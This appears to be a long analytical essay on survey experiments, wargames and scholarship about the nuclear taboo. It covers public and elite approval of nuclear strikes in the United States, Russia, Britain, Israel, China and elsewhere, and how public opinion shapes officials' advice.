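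An invented example shows why this design can produce lower figures without contradicting the older ones. Suppose a story has three features that can each favor a nuclear strike or not: the strike works better than the alternative, the enemy can't retaliate, and few civilians die. Suppose 60% of people approve when all three favor the strike, and 20% approve in each of the other seven combinations. A researcher who tests only the most favorable combination will report 60%. One who gives all eight combinations equal weight will report (60 + 7 × 20) / 8 = 25%. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on treating every combination as equally common, and governments are more likely to consider a nuclear strike when circumstances favor it.

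### General rules and particular wars

Ordinary polls make the taboo look much stronger than the scenarios do. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which Carpenter directs, surveyed 1,500 Americans through YouGov in July and August 2024. According to UMass Amherst, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike against a civilian populated area. The figure was the same among veterans and active-duty personnel. The most common reasons people gave for never using nuclear weapons were environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians.

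Half of one group in the 2024 Iran experiment chose to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon to save 40,000 soldiers, only weeks after 83% of a different sample wanted such strikes outlawed. If both figures described the same people, at least 33% (83 + 50 − 100) would want such strikes outlawed and also choose one. This is only a rough guide because the samples differed, but the overlap is too large to dismiss as a sampling accident.

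The two answers are compatible because the questions differ. The Lab asks what the law should be, and people often want a strict law that they would break in an emergency. A father who favors a low speed limit outside a school may still speed past it with an injured child in the car. The general question, like the one in the Italian poll, also gives respondents no reason to accept a strike. The phrase "a civilian populated area" makes respondents think of people like themselves, whereas by the end of the Iran story many blame the people of Mashhad for the war.

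Political scientists have long known of similar gaps. Gelpi and Assaf's *The Trump Taboo Test* cites research from the 1960s onwards showing that people who support free speech in principle may be very willing to silence those they disagree with. It also cites a Knowledge Networks poll from March 2004, in which 60% of Americans would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack and another 21% would never use them. The combined 81% is close to the Lab's 83% twenty years later, although the questions differ. General opposition to nuclear use seems to be widespread and fairly stable.

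A later survey suggests that the Lab's results also depend on how it words its questions. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports on 750 veterans and active-duty personnel surveyed in June 2025, while first Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Only 21% said nuclear weapons should never be used under any circumstances, and 47% would permit them in limited and extreme circumstances. Of those who wanted limits, who could evidently choose several, 62% would allow nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, but only 33% would confine it to strictly military targets. A year earlier, 83% of a similar group had said that strikes on populated areas should never be legal. People apparently object to such strikes when a question draws attention to civilians, and think of other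 restrictions first when it doesn't.

The 2025 survey also described an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Of these military-trained respondents, 44% said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Many of the rest wrote that they would ask for more information, protest to their superiors or resign.

Carpenter interprets these surveys as a sign that the taboo may be getting stronger. Her main evidence from 2025 is that support for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons fell by 10 points during the two weeks of the survey. If each of its three phases had about 250 respondents, the margin of error on that drop is about 8 points, so there probably was a real decline. But this is an opinion about who should decide, and someone can want a second person to approve a launch without finding a launch unthinkable.

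### Odds that no government could know

The stories state exact odds of success and numbers of American deaths, which no government could know. A government's experts would disagree, and some of their estimates would turn out badly wrong. Respondents who accept these figures are judging a much easier case than a president would face, and people may be most willing to set a norm aside when the case is easy. Gelpi and Assaf make the related complaint that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes and context.

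Researchers accept this artificiality because it gives them control. Stating the odds, as the commander's forecast does in the Korean story, keeps researchers from mistaking doubts about whether an attack would work for moral objections. Kreps and Roblin (2019), in *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity*, attribute the popularity of survey experiments largely to their internal validity, the confidence that a change in the text caused the change in the answers. But this control can reduce external validity, the confidence that the result holds outside the survey.

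The 2013 results give some idea of how much the false precision matters. If a respondent believes there is only an even chance that the generals are right about the nuclear strike's 45-point advantage, and that otherwise the two strikes are equally good, the expected advantage is 22.5 points. This is close to the version with a 20-point advantage, in which 51.4% preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 68.6% when the advantage was 45 points. This much doubt might therefore reduce preference for the nuclear strike by about 17 points. It would reduce approval less, since 48% approved even when the nuclear strike had no advantage.

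The certainty in these scenarios is also less artificial for the public than for the president. Citizens in a crisis mostly hear what their government chooses to tell them, and a government that wanted to use a nuclear weapon would have good reason to present its estimates as firm. The American government presented its claims about Iraqi weapons this way in 2003. So the scenarios are a reasonable imitation of a leader's case to the public, at least until critics begin to question the figures, but a poor imitation of the decision the leader has to make.

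### A real candidate's proposal

Gelpi and Assaf tested the norm without using a hypothetical war. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump said that he would consider using nuclear weapons against the Islamic State group (ISIS) and that allies such as Japan should perhaps have nuclear weapons of their own. American politicians had avoided such positions for decades. Voters tend to adopt the opinions of candidates they already support, so if Republicans held the nuclear norms weakly, Trump's remarks should have changed their views.

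Gelpi and Assaf, then at Ohio State University, surveyed 1,567 adults in the week before the election, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each person read a news story, based on real coverage, in which a Republican criticized President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, supported nuclear weapons for allies, or was willing to consider a nuclear strike on ISIS. Half the stories attributed the words to Trump and half to Paul Evans, an invented Senate candidate. Responses did not differ significantly by speaker, so Gelpi and Assaf combined the two versions. The table shows how Republicans answered. For the last four rows, the comparison group read the story about the Iran agreement.

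| Republicans' answer | After a story on another subject | After a story on this subject |
|---|---|---|
| The Iran agreement makes the world less safe | 57% and 63% | 78% |
| Oppose the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons | 29% | 24% |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is "very important" | 77% | 57% |
| The US should be willing to use nuclear weapons first | 40% | 32% |
| Favor using tactical nuclear weapons against ISIS | 44% | 43% |

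Republicans followed their party's criticism of the Iran agreement, an ordinary partisan issue, but not the proposal to use nuclear weapons first. If anything, they became less supportive of it. However, they came to think preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was less important, which Gelpi and Assaf regard as a possible early sign of erosion. Democrats hardly reacted to any of the stories.

Gelpi and Assaf conclude that Americans who support the norm have internalized it. The result is encouraging, but only about 175 Republicans read each story, so the margin of error on these differences is roughly 10 points. The story about ISIS could have raised support for the strike by as much as 9 points without being detectable in the survey, though an effect as large as the one on the Iran agreement is unlikely. Republicans willing to follow Trump on ISIS may already have done so months earlier,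 when they first heard him. That can't be the whole explanation, because his attacks on the Iran agreement weren't new either.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested loyalty to a politician more than willingness to accept losses to keep the norm. Respondents to the ISIS question read that some Americans thought nuclear weapons would end the conflict quickly and save lives, but they were given no odds and no number of lives. About 31% of all respondents favored the strike, compared with 27% who accepted first use in principle, so naming a hated enemy and giving a few reasons for and against added only about 4 points. Approval in the Syrian and Iranian stories was far higher, probably because respondents there could see exactly what harm would follow from restraint. Trump's proposal was closer to what politicians normally say, so the ISIS figure may be the better guide to public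 opinion before a government has made a detailed case for a strike.

### Conflation and omission

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin make a criticism that better questionnaires would not address. They argue that recent experimental research, which they call the "second wave" of work on nuclear non-use, has reduced the subject to a contest between rational calculation and moral norms. They accuse it of a "sin of conflation" about rational calculation and a "sin of omission" about moral norms.

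The two conflated reasons why a state might fear retaliation are the damage the enemy could do and the credibility of its threat, meaning how likely the enemy is to carry it out. President Eisenhower threatened aggressors with massive nuclear retaliation, which would have devastated them. But his critics doubted he would carry out the threat, because doing so could have been suicidal for the United States.

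Goddard and Larkin show why the distinction matters with the example of new precision weapons. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five meters of its target. They cite an estimate that a strike on China's missile silos with existing American missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precise low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. If governments are restrained by the destruction a nuclear war would cause, such weapons make war more likely because using them seems less catastrophic, but if governments are restrained by the credibility of nuclear threats, the same weapons make it less likely because the enemy will believe that its opponent would use them.

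Experimenters treat a norm as a fixed rule that people have absorbed to varying degrees, and measure how much pressure it withstands. Goddard and Larkin prefer to study what this omits, "norm contestation", in which people argue about what a norm means and which of several conflicting norms should prevail. In the 1980s, for example, America's Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, replied that the moral course was to build more accurate weapons that would kill fewer people unintentionally. He used the bishops' concern for civilians to defend nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin think something similar happens in surveys, where respondents who approve of a strike often appeal to self-defense. These respondents are still reasoning morally when they put one norm above another.

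The charge of conflation barely affects the Syrian and Iranian results, because the enemy in those stories had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The charge of omission is more serious. It doesn't change the finding that approval rises when a nuclear strike works better or saves more soldiers, but it weakens the inference that people who approve have no relevant norms. Dolan's work on tragic choices also weakens that inference.

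Goddard and Larkin report a disagreement about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Carpenter and Montgomery think it can, and compare it to the prohibition on killing, which allows for self-defense. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, replies that a taboo allows no exceptions. Tannenwald's description of the taboo as a bright line is closer to Müller's view. If people set the prohibition aside whenever they can appeal to another respectable value, it is a strong presumption against nuclear use rather than a taboo, and some respondents give it up for modest gains.

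The theory of contestation also has a weakness that Goddard and Larkin partly concede. They describe the link between norms and outcomes as indeterminate, since it depends on which arguments win. The theory can therefore explain almost any survey result after the fact, but predicting one would require knowing in advance which arguments tend to win. Goddard and Larkin suggest exposing respondents to rival norms and letting them explain their choices. Sagan and Valentino's experiment with arguments and counter-arguments, published the same month, does much of this. In that experiment, the warning about precedent fared better than appeals to law or morality.

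Goddard and Larkin nevertheless doubt that surveys of the general public are worth doing. They would rather study officials and experts, who know the strategy and the law, and they worry that a questionnaire about precise nuclear weapons could lead people to believe that such weapons are humane and legal. The results of *Breaking Bad?* make this worry reasonable. They also recommend a short explanation at the end of the survey, which would be an easy precaution.

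The existing experiments are more reassuring than Goddard and Larkin's worst case, in which people come to treat precise nuclear weapons as conventional. In both the Syrian experiment and the one with six weapons, respondents still preferred a conventional strike to an otherwise similar nuclear strike that killed no more people. But neither story included anyone arguing, as Wohlstetter did, that a precise nuclear weapon is the humane choice.

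## Approval when the enemy can retaliate, and in other countries

The enemies in the best-known scenarios could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda was two weeks away from a working bomb, and American aircraft had already destroyed Iran's nuclear sites. A president at war with Russia or North Korea, and the voters he had to persuade, would have to consider nuclear retaliation. The respondents were also nearly all American, and some scholars think Americans are unusually ready to use force.

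### What the risk of retaliation changes

In the al-Qaeda story, a nuclear strike twice as likely to work as the conventional one saves about 27,000 American lives in expectation. Suppose the enemy could hit back and kill a million Americans. The nuclear strike would then cause more American deaths than it prevented, in expectation, if it raised the chance of such an attack by more than 2.7 percentage points, since 0.027 × 1,000,000 = 27,000. Someone with no moral objection to nuclear weapons could easily oppose the strike for that reason.

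Refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of a taboo when the enemy has nuclear weapons. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls experiments with nuclear-armed enemies a relatively easy test of the norm, because respondents have a selfish reason to refuse. Battistelli and Farruggia report that Sagan and Valentino defend their scenarios about terrorists and Iran as realistic tests, set in conditions where a taboo might be needed to prevent nuclear use.

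In a war between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation already gives leaders a reason to hold back, so a taboo matters most when the enemy has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Survey stories about such an enemy can therefore test the taboo. But approval of 50 or 60% in those stories is a poor guide to how the public would react to a strike on Russia.

Approval of using nuclear weapons is lower in experiments where the enemy also has them. Lauren Sukin published one such experiment, run in the United States and South Korea, in 2020. Schwartz reports that majorities in both countries opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with Russia or North Korea, even when those countries had threatened to use theirs. More people were willing to use them after an enemy nuclear strike. In a 2019 survey about North Korea by Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, people were also less willing to use nuclear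 weapons than in the experiments about terrorists and Iran.

It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from retaliation, because the stories also differ in what is at stake and what else the government could do. In the Korean story that compared nuclear with chemical strikes, the coalition had destroyed all of North Korea's warheads, but only 21% of respondents approved of the nuclear strikes, so approval can evidently be low without any risk of nuclear retaliation. To measure the effect of possible retaliation, a researcher would need to give all respondents the same story, except that half would read that the enemy has ten warheads left and half that it has none.

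In such an experiment, mostly people who judge a strike by its consequences should change their minds, since anyone who rejects nuclear use on principle would refuse in both versions. The people who care most about their compatriots might also be the most cautious, because retaliation would kill their compatriots.

Evidence from South Asia points the other way. In the winter of 2023, researchers asked Pakistanis in person and Indians by phone about an escalating crisis over Kashmir, which both countries claim. Both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on the other's territory could endanger the attacker's own land and people. Even so, substantial numbers on each side were willing to use nuclear weapons first. People who strongly favored their compatriots over citizens of the rival country were especially likely to choose the most severe response. Vivid information about radiation and heat made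 them less inclined to retaliate, so some may not have pictured what a nuclear exchange would be like.

Danger can also increase approval. Doreen Horschig tested this in Israel using terror management theory, which tries to explain how people cope with knowing that they will die. She reports in Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* that respondents she reminded of their mortality were more likely to support a nuclear strike. She believes that people facing an existential threat abandon their moral principles in favor of an aggressive defense that they expect to destroy the source of the threat.

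These results are compatible if approval depends on whether people think the strike would provoke an attack on their own city or could prevent one that was coming anyway. Fear of an attack is a reason to oppose the strike in the first case and to approve of it in the second. So the finding that personal risk lowers approval probably holds only when people think using the weapon creates the risk.

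### Russians and a war with NATO

Russia is a useful case because its government has made nuclear threats during a real war. In *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?*, Smetana and Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians about a hypothetical conflict with NATO in the Baltic states. In the scenario, Moscow considers limited use of nuclear weapons to frighten NATO into backing down, a strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate". It could detonate a nuclear weapon as a demonstration or use one against a NATO base.

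An overwhelming majority would rather have risked military defeat than agree to either. A government can stage a demonstration without killing anybody, so concern for civilians is unlikely to explain the aversion to it. That leaves fear of NATO's response or an objection to nuclear use itself. Schwartz notes that the Russians in this study were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one, so opposition to war in general can't be the whole explanation.

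Some respondents read that NATO missiles had also hit Russian territory, but this had no statistically significant effect on approval of nuclear use. In the Iranian story, by contrast, many Americans seemed to want revenge for an attack on an aircraft carrier. Perhaps Russians felt less anger, or perhaps they were angry but still thought that nuclear escalation against NATO would be suicidal. Gender, moral values and attitudes towards one's own and other groups were among the main differences between supporters and opponents of nuclear use.

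After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, members of the Russian elite called for nuclear strikes. Smetana and Onderco then ran a new preregistered experiment on another representative sample. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion.

Politicians' threats don't seem to easily increase public approval of nuclear use. Gelpi and Assaf found something similar among Republicans who read about Donald Trump's willingness to consider a strike on ISIS. But stable approval doesn't show that the norm was unharmed. Smetana and Onderco attribute the stability to two changes that offset each other. Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use, but also more worried that NATO would retaliate.

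Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of Russians approved before the war. If familiarity then won over another 6% and fear put off 6%, a survey would still find 15%. But the norm would be weaker, because some of the opposition would now come from fear rather than moral objection. If NATO later seemed less likely to respond, approval could rise to about 21% without any further propaganda. A taboo theorist should worry about this sort of erosion, which a total approval figure would miss.

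The two surveys also lack random assignment, because researchers can't randomly expose people to war. Many Russians who opposed the invasion left, which should have raised approval of nuclear strikes among those who remained. People may also be careful about what they tell pollsters in wartime. But when prominent Russians are calling for nuclear strikes, the cautious answer is presumably to approve, so caution is unlikely to explain why approval stayed low.

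Russian respondents disapproved of nuclear use at similar levels whether the conflict was in the Baltic states or in Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so if only the target's own arsenal deterred Russians, more of them should have approved of nuclear use in Crimea. However, they may have expected NATO to respond there too, and many Russians regard Crimea as part of Russia, where they would be unlikely to want a nuclear explosion.

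The war did change attitudes toward hosting nuclear weapons in Germany and the Netherlands, which rely on American nuclear protection. Battistelli and Farruggia cite research showing that opinion there moved from opposing to supporting the stationing of NATO missiles. The Germans and Dutch were considering how to deter an attack, whereas the Russians were judging whether to launch one. A war can evidently make people value nuclear weapons more without making them more willing to use them.

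### Britain, France, Israel and China

The American results might reflect an unusually warlike public, as the American writer Robert Kagan suggested when he claimed that Americans are from Mars and Europeans from Venus. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) tested this by giving the Libyan story to American, British, French and Israeli respondents. In the story, terrorists are planning a chemical attack on Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on the respondent's country.

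The terrorists were expected to kill about 3,000 people. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, so it would save 2,700 people in expectation. The conventional strike had a 45% chance and would save 1,350. Either strike would kill 2,700 Libyans. Choosing the nuclear strike would save another 1,350 of the respondents' compatriots in expectation. In the al-Qaeda story, doubling the chance of success saved about twenty times as many.

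Even with this smaller benefit, a majority or near majority in each country was willing to support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the conventional option. Support declined when more civilians would die. Israelis were the most hawkish, followed by the French and Americans at about the same level, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. Britons had also approved of nuclear strikes less than Americans did in the Korean story. Dill and colleagues conclude that categorical prohibitions do little to shape opinion in any of the four countries, and that people's retributiveness and their preference for compatriots over foreigners help explain who supports a strike.

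The stakes were low, so it is harder here than with the al-Qaeda result to argue that anyone would have broken a taboo to prevent such a catastrophe. But respondents read in the headline that, according to the military, the nuclear strike would double the chances of destroying the lab. Few will have converted that into 1,350 expected deaths, and many may have reacted to the word "doubles". They may also have imagined themselves among the victims, because the threat was a terrorist attack on a major city in their own country.

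Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland object that several ordinary polls find relatively strong opposition to nuclear use in Britain, France and the United States. The difference between these polls and the experiments resembles the difference between Americans' answers about general rules and about particular wars, and probably has the same explanation. Critics of the method also worry that a story about an imminent attack makes respondents too emotional to answer carefully. Dill and colleagues reply that their respondents may not be emotional enough. They argue that reading an invented article creates much less urgency than Americans felt in 1945, so the experiments are more likely to understate support in a real war.

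That reply is only partly convincing. Real fear and anger would lead some people to support a strike, but a real crisis would also bring opposition politicians, protests and pictures of the victims, none of which appear in the article.

The same three researchers studied how people in the United States, Britain and Israel choose between protecting their own soldiers and sparing foreign civilians. According to an announcement from ELAC, Oxford University's institute for ethics and armed conflict, their article *Inconstant Care* found that Israelis were significantly more likely to put their soldiers first. Israelis were also more nationalistic and more likely to believe that soldiers had not consented to the risks they faced. Israel drafts most of its soldiers, so this belief is largely accurate. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how each country recruits its army rather than how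 much its people value foreign lives.

A newer survey dataset, described in an article with Sukin as corresponding author, also indicates that publics neither always reject nuclear weapons nor always accept them.

Evidence from China is thinner. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) lists China among the countries where a majority or near majority would support their government using nuclear weapons if it improved military effectiveness or saved soldiers. *Chinese Views on Nuclear Weapons* (Egel and Hines 2021) is an online survey, and online samples in China tend to miss older and rural people. Respondents may also wonder whether the authorities can see their answers, and it isn't obvious which answer would seem safer. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so a loyal citizen might reject a first strike because the government does, or approve of one because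 the survey scenario describes the government as considering it. The Chinese figures make it less likely that support for nuclear use is peculiar to Western democracies, but they are a weak basis for ranking China against other countries.

### Judging another country's strike

All these surveys ask people about a strike by their own government or in their country's defense. People might approve out of loyalty and still condemn the same strike by a foreign country. To test whether the taboo applies only to other countries, Schwartz randomly varied which country carries out the nuclear strike in the al-Qaeda and Iranian stories.

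Schwartz ran four experiments in 2021 with about 3,250 people, three in the United States and one in India. In the first, respondents learned that a strike on an Islamic State weapons lab had already happened and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The attacker was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan. The second used the proposed strike on an Iranian city, with 100,000 civilian deaths and either the United States or Israel as the attacker. The other two used the weapons lab scenario again. The table shows approval of the nuclear strikes. Shares marked "about" are calculated from the gaps and ranges he reports.

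| Respondents and target | Own country strikes | Ally or partner strikes | Another country strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, terrorist lab (June) | 53.8% | 54.3% (France) | about 44% (Pakistan), about 40% (Russia) |
| Americans, Iranian city (July) | 53.7% | 48.9% (Israel) | – |
| Indians, terrorist lab (September) | 55.7% | 54.5% (United States) | about 37% (Pakistan) |
| Americans, terrorist lab (December) | 62.9% | – | about 47% (Russia) |

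Respondents' approval of an ally's strike was never significantly lower than their approval of a strike by their own country. This surprised Schwartz, who had put on record beforehand that he expected a gap. But with around 200 people per group, the comparison between France and the United States has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a sizeable difference could go undetected in that comparison alone. Averaging the three comparisons, with more weight on the larger samples, gives a gap of just under 3 points with a margin of about 5. Approval may therefore be slightly lower for an ally's strike, but probably not much lower.

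Schwartz explains this with in-group bias, the tendency to judge one's own side more kindly, and with Fiske and Rai's theory of virtuous violence. An ally's strike on a shared enemy protects the group, so people can regard it as virtuous. In the first experiment, 89% of those who called the strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17% of those who called it unethical. He notes that people may have decided whether they approved before deciding whether it was ethical.

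Americans approved less of the Russian and Pakistani strikes, but the December experiment, which also varied the weapon, makes it doubtful that this reflects a taboo that applies to other countries. About 47% of Americans approved when Russia used a nuclear weapon and about 49% when it used conventional ones. When the United States was the attacker, the figures were 62.9% and 72.8%. Respondents seem to have disliked Russia using force at all, and the nuclear weapon lowered their approval only slightly further. If anything, using a nuclear weapon lowered approval more for the United States (about 10 points) than for Russia (about 2 points), although that difference could be chance in groups this small.

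In the second experiment, 40.1% preferred the American nuclear strike on the city when the alternative was continuing the ground war in Iran, well below the 55.6% that Sagan and Valentino found in 2015. About a third preferred the strike when the alternative was bringing all the soldiers home before Iran surrendered. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have become somewhat stronger since 2015, but he also recruited his sample differently. His two American surveys about the weapons lab, six months apart, differ by 9 points on the same strike, so modest changes between surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

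### Whether foreign outrage would restrain a leader

American leaders have often expected foreigners to be appalled if the United States used nuclear weapons. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people abroad would doubt its justice, particularly in Western Europe. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". In 1966, a report for the American government on using tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia warned that Japan might renounce its treaty obligations in response.

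Schwartz thinks such fears are exaggerated. His results do show that about half the public in an allied country may approve of a strike if it succeeds and the target is one they also fear. This is also a problem for the tradition account of restraint, which relies on leaders expecting damage to their country's reputation. If friendly publics don't think less of the attacker, the tradition depends more on leaders' fear of setting a precedent.

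But the cases that worried Dulles and his colleagues were different. Western Europeans lived within reach of Soviet bombs and could have died in a war that an American strike began. In Schwartz's stories, the strike gives the allied public some protection and exposes them to no such risk. Only the Indian respondents judged an American strike from abroad, and its target was a terrorist lab that could have threatened them too. The Japanese in 1966 had no comparable reason to welcome a nuclear attack in Vietnam. Allison, Herzog and Jiyoung Ko's *Under the Umbrella* (2022) covers nuclear crises and the protection nuclear powers offer their allies, but as Schwartz notes, it did not separate reactions to different attackers.

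A nuclear strike that 54% of people support in an online survey could still break up an alliance. If about half the voters in an allied country disapprove of the strike, many of them intensely, their government may have to close bases or withdraw troops to stay in power. Surveys that count approval don't measure how many people would protest or change their vote.

Leaders act on the reaction they expect, so a president who wrongly believes that allies would desert him has the same reason to hold back as one who is right. Schwartz recognizes this, and worries that leaders would show less restraint if they learned that foreign publics are more tolerant than they had assumed. Leaders also consider opinion at home. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that public support makes policymakers more willing to endorse first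 use against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

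## Whether public approval influences those who decide

The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, which announces a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, objects that the people surveyed could not have ordered a nuclear strike. The experiments cast doubt on whether the American public holds a norm against using nuclear weapons. But presidents, ministers and their advisers make that decision, and they could hold a strong taboo that polls of citizens would miss.

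The objection succeeds only if elites (politicians, officials and security experts) are both more restrained than the public and unmoved by what the public wants. There is good evidence that they are more restrained, but they seem to respond to public opinion, at least when the enemy has no nuclear weapons.

### The gap between elites and citizens

Surveys since 2013 suggest that elites and the public think differently about nuclear weapons, although Press and colleagues suspected that year that the two might think much alike. When Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf put a hypothetical scenario to representative samples of British citizens and members of Parliament, the parliamentarians were significantly more averse to both nuclear and chemical strikes. British citizens already rejected chemical strikes more than nuclear ones in the Korean story. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues,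 2025) cites the parliamentary survey as evidence that elites strongly oppose nuclear use even when it would have major military advantages. Among citizens, a large military advantage raises approval more reliably than any other factor.

The gap also exists outside Britain. *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons*, by Smetana and Onderco, found that German parliamentarians and citizens differ in their views on nuclear use and on whether the world could ever get rid of nuclear weapons.

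In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and on American military officers and strategists after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Logan's explanation is that most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. Members of the public who knew more, or for whom the issue mattered more, answered more like the elites.

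This last result is a correlation, and people who read about nuclear weapons probably differ from others in many ways. But Koch and Wells's experiment supports a role for knowledge, because a randomly assigned description of the victims sharply lowered approval. Military experience alone doesn't seem to produce the gap, since the veterans and active-duty personnel in Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) were as likely as the general population to want nuclear strikes on populated areas outlawed.

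If Logan is right, a long crisis should make the public more cautious, since people would hear about nuclear weapons every day. His explanation also weakens the case for a taboo among elites. If officers are reluctant because they understand better than the public how a nuclear war could escalate, they are weighing consequences rather than observing a taboo.

### What officials said in wargames

Wargames give a better view of elite reasoning than questionnaires. During the Cold War, senior American officials played through invented crises in teams and then discussed why they had acted as they had. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of these games to study why players held back from nuclear attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, describes the evidence as 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and others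 against opponents without nuclear weapons.

Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason. The table shows how many games contained each, according to Ludvik.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not help | 9 |
| The country's reputation would suffer | 8 |
| It would be unethical | 3 |
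| It would set a precedent | 1 |

(Ludvik later gives the number for ethics as two.) Officials' reasoning in these games largely fit the tradition account of restraint, except that they almost never mentioned precedent. Precedent was the main reason citizens gave for opposing the strike in the al-Qaeda story. Officials may have needed it less, because the threat of retaliation gave them a more immediate reason to hold back.

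Ludvik concludes that the records show a notable lack of support for a nuclear taboo. One can object that people don't argue for what they take for granted, so a taboo could exist without appearing in the records. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) gives this objection some support. It studies wargames held in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and describes players who had often fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. As its title indicates, people can make moral choices without using moral terms.

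But the players in Pauly's games were willing to discuss nuclear use. After a 1972 game called EPSILON, participants reported that nobody would assure them that the conflict would not escalate, or that escalation would achieve anything worthwhile. They were looking for someone to make the case for nuclear weapons and couldn't find one. In another game, DETEX, the designers had tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

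DETEX suggests another reason elites are more cautious than survey respondents. A survey story fixes the odds of success. In a wargame, the designers can make the situation favorable, but the players judge for themselves what a strike would accomplish, and experienced officials tend to think of ways it could go wrong.

But the difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because Stanford undergraduates played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials.

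Wargames also have no real consequences, which could make players either bolder or more careful than they would be in office. Still, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that it showed how realistic the recent games had been. Ludvik has more serious doubts about how to interpret the records, and finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint in a game about a "Poland crisis" means little if the crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary or Czechoslovakia, when NATO never came close to fighting. Players gave fear of retaliation as their only reason for restraint in five games, and doubts about usefulness as their only reason in one. Ethics and reputation always appeared alongside other reasons, so the records can't show whether either would have been enough to stop a strike.

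### Telling officials what the public wants

*Atomic responsiveness* tests whether elites change their advice when they learn what the public thinks. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 British parliamentarians and, through Prolific, 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Each participant imagined being the national security adviser and read a classified memorandum about a crisis.

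In one memorandum, the president or prime minister has publicly threatened Iran with a "devastating nuclear response" if it uses chemical weapons. Iran then attacks military bases with nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops from the participant's country and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear strike has a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile but would cause significant collateral damage. A conventional strike has a moderate chance and would cause less damage. The government is divided over which to use. Except for about a third of the government employees, participants also read one of two versions of a poll taken before the attack. In one version, 81% of citizens supported a nuclear response, and in the other, 81% opposed it.

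The table shows the share who said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike, and the share who thought the president or prime minister was likely to prefer one.

| Participants | Would advise it, public opposed | Would advise it, public in favor | Expect leader to prefer it, public opposed | Expect leader to prefer it, public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
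| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

The effect on advice was 23 points among American government employees and 16 among each British group. With roughly 140 people per version, the government employees' figures have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the effects are very unlikely to be zero. The result for parliamentarians is less certain, because there were only about 50 people per version and the margin is about 17 points. The researchers' own test, which uses the full seven-point scale, falls just short of conventional significance. But the effect is the same size as the one among British government employees, and it is close to earlier results on ordinary military force cited by Smetana and colleagues, which range from 15 points among American officers to 19 among British parliamentarians.

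Public support in this experiment's polls was 81% in one version and at most 19% in the other, a difference of at least 62 points. If advice changes in proportion to public support, a 10-point rise in support would increase the share of American officials who advise a strike by about 4 points (23 × 10 / 62), and the British share by less than 3. Real publics are closer to evenly divided, so a typical poll might have little effect on advice. But officials may respond mainly to which side has a majority, in which case a move from 45% to 55% would change their advice by more than this estimate.

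The leader's public threat probably made the poll more influential. Backing down from such a threat can damage a leader politically at home, which political scientists call a domestic audience cost. Smetana and colleagues assume that public opinion would matter much less if the government had made a vaguer threat or none.

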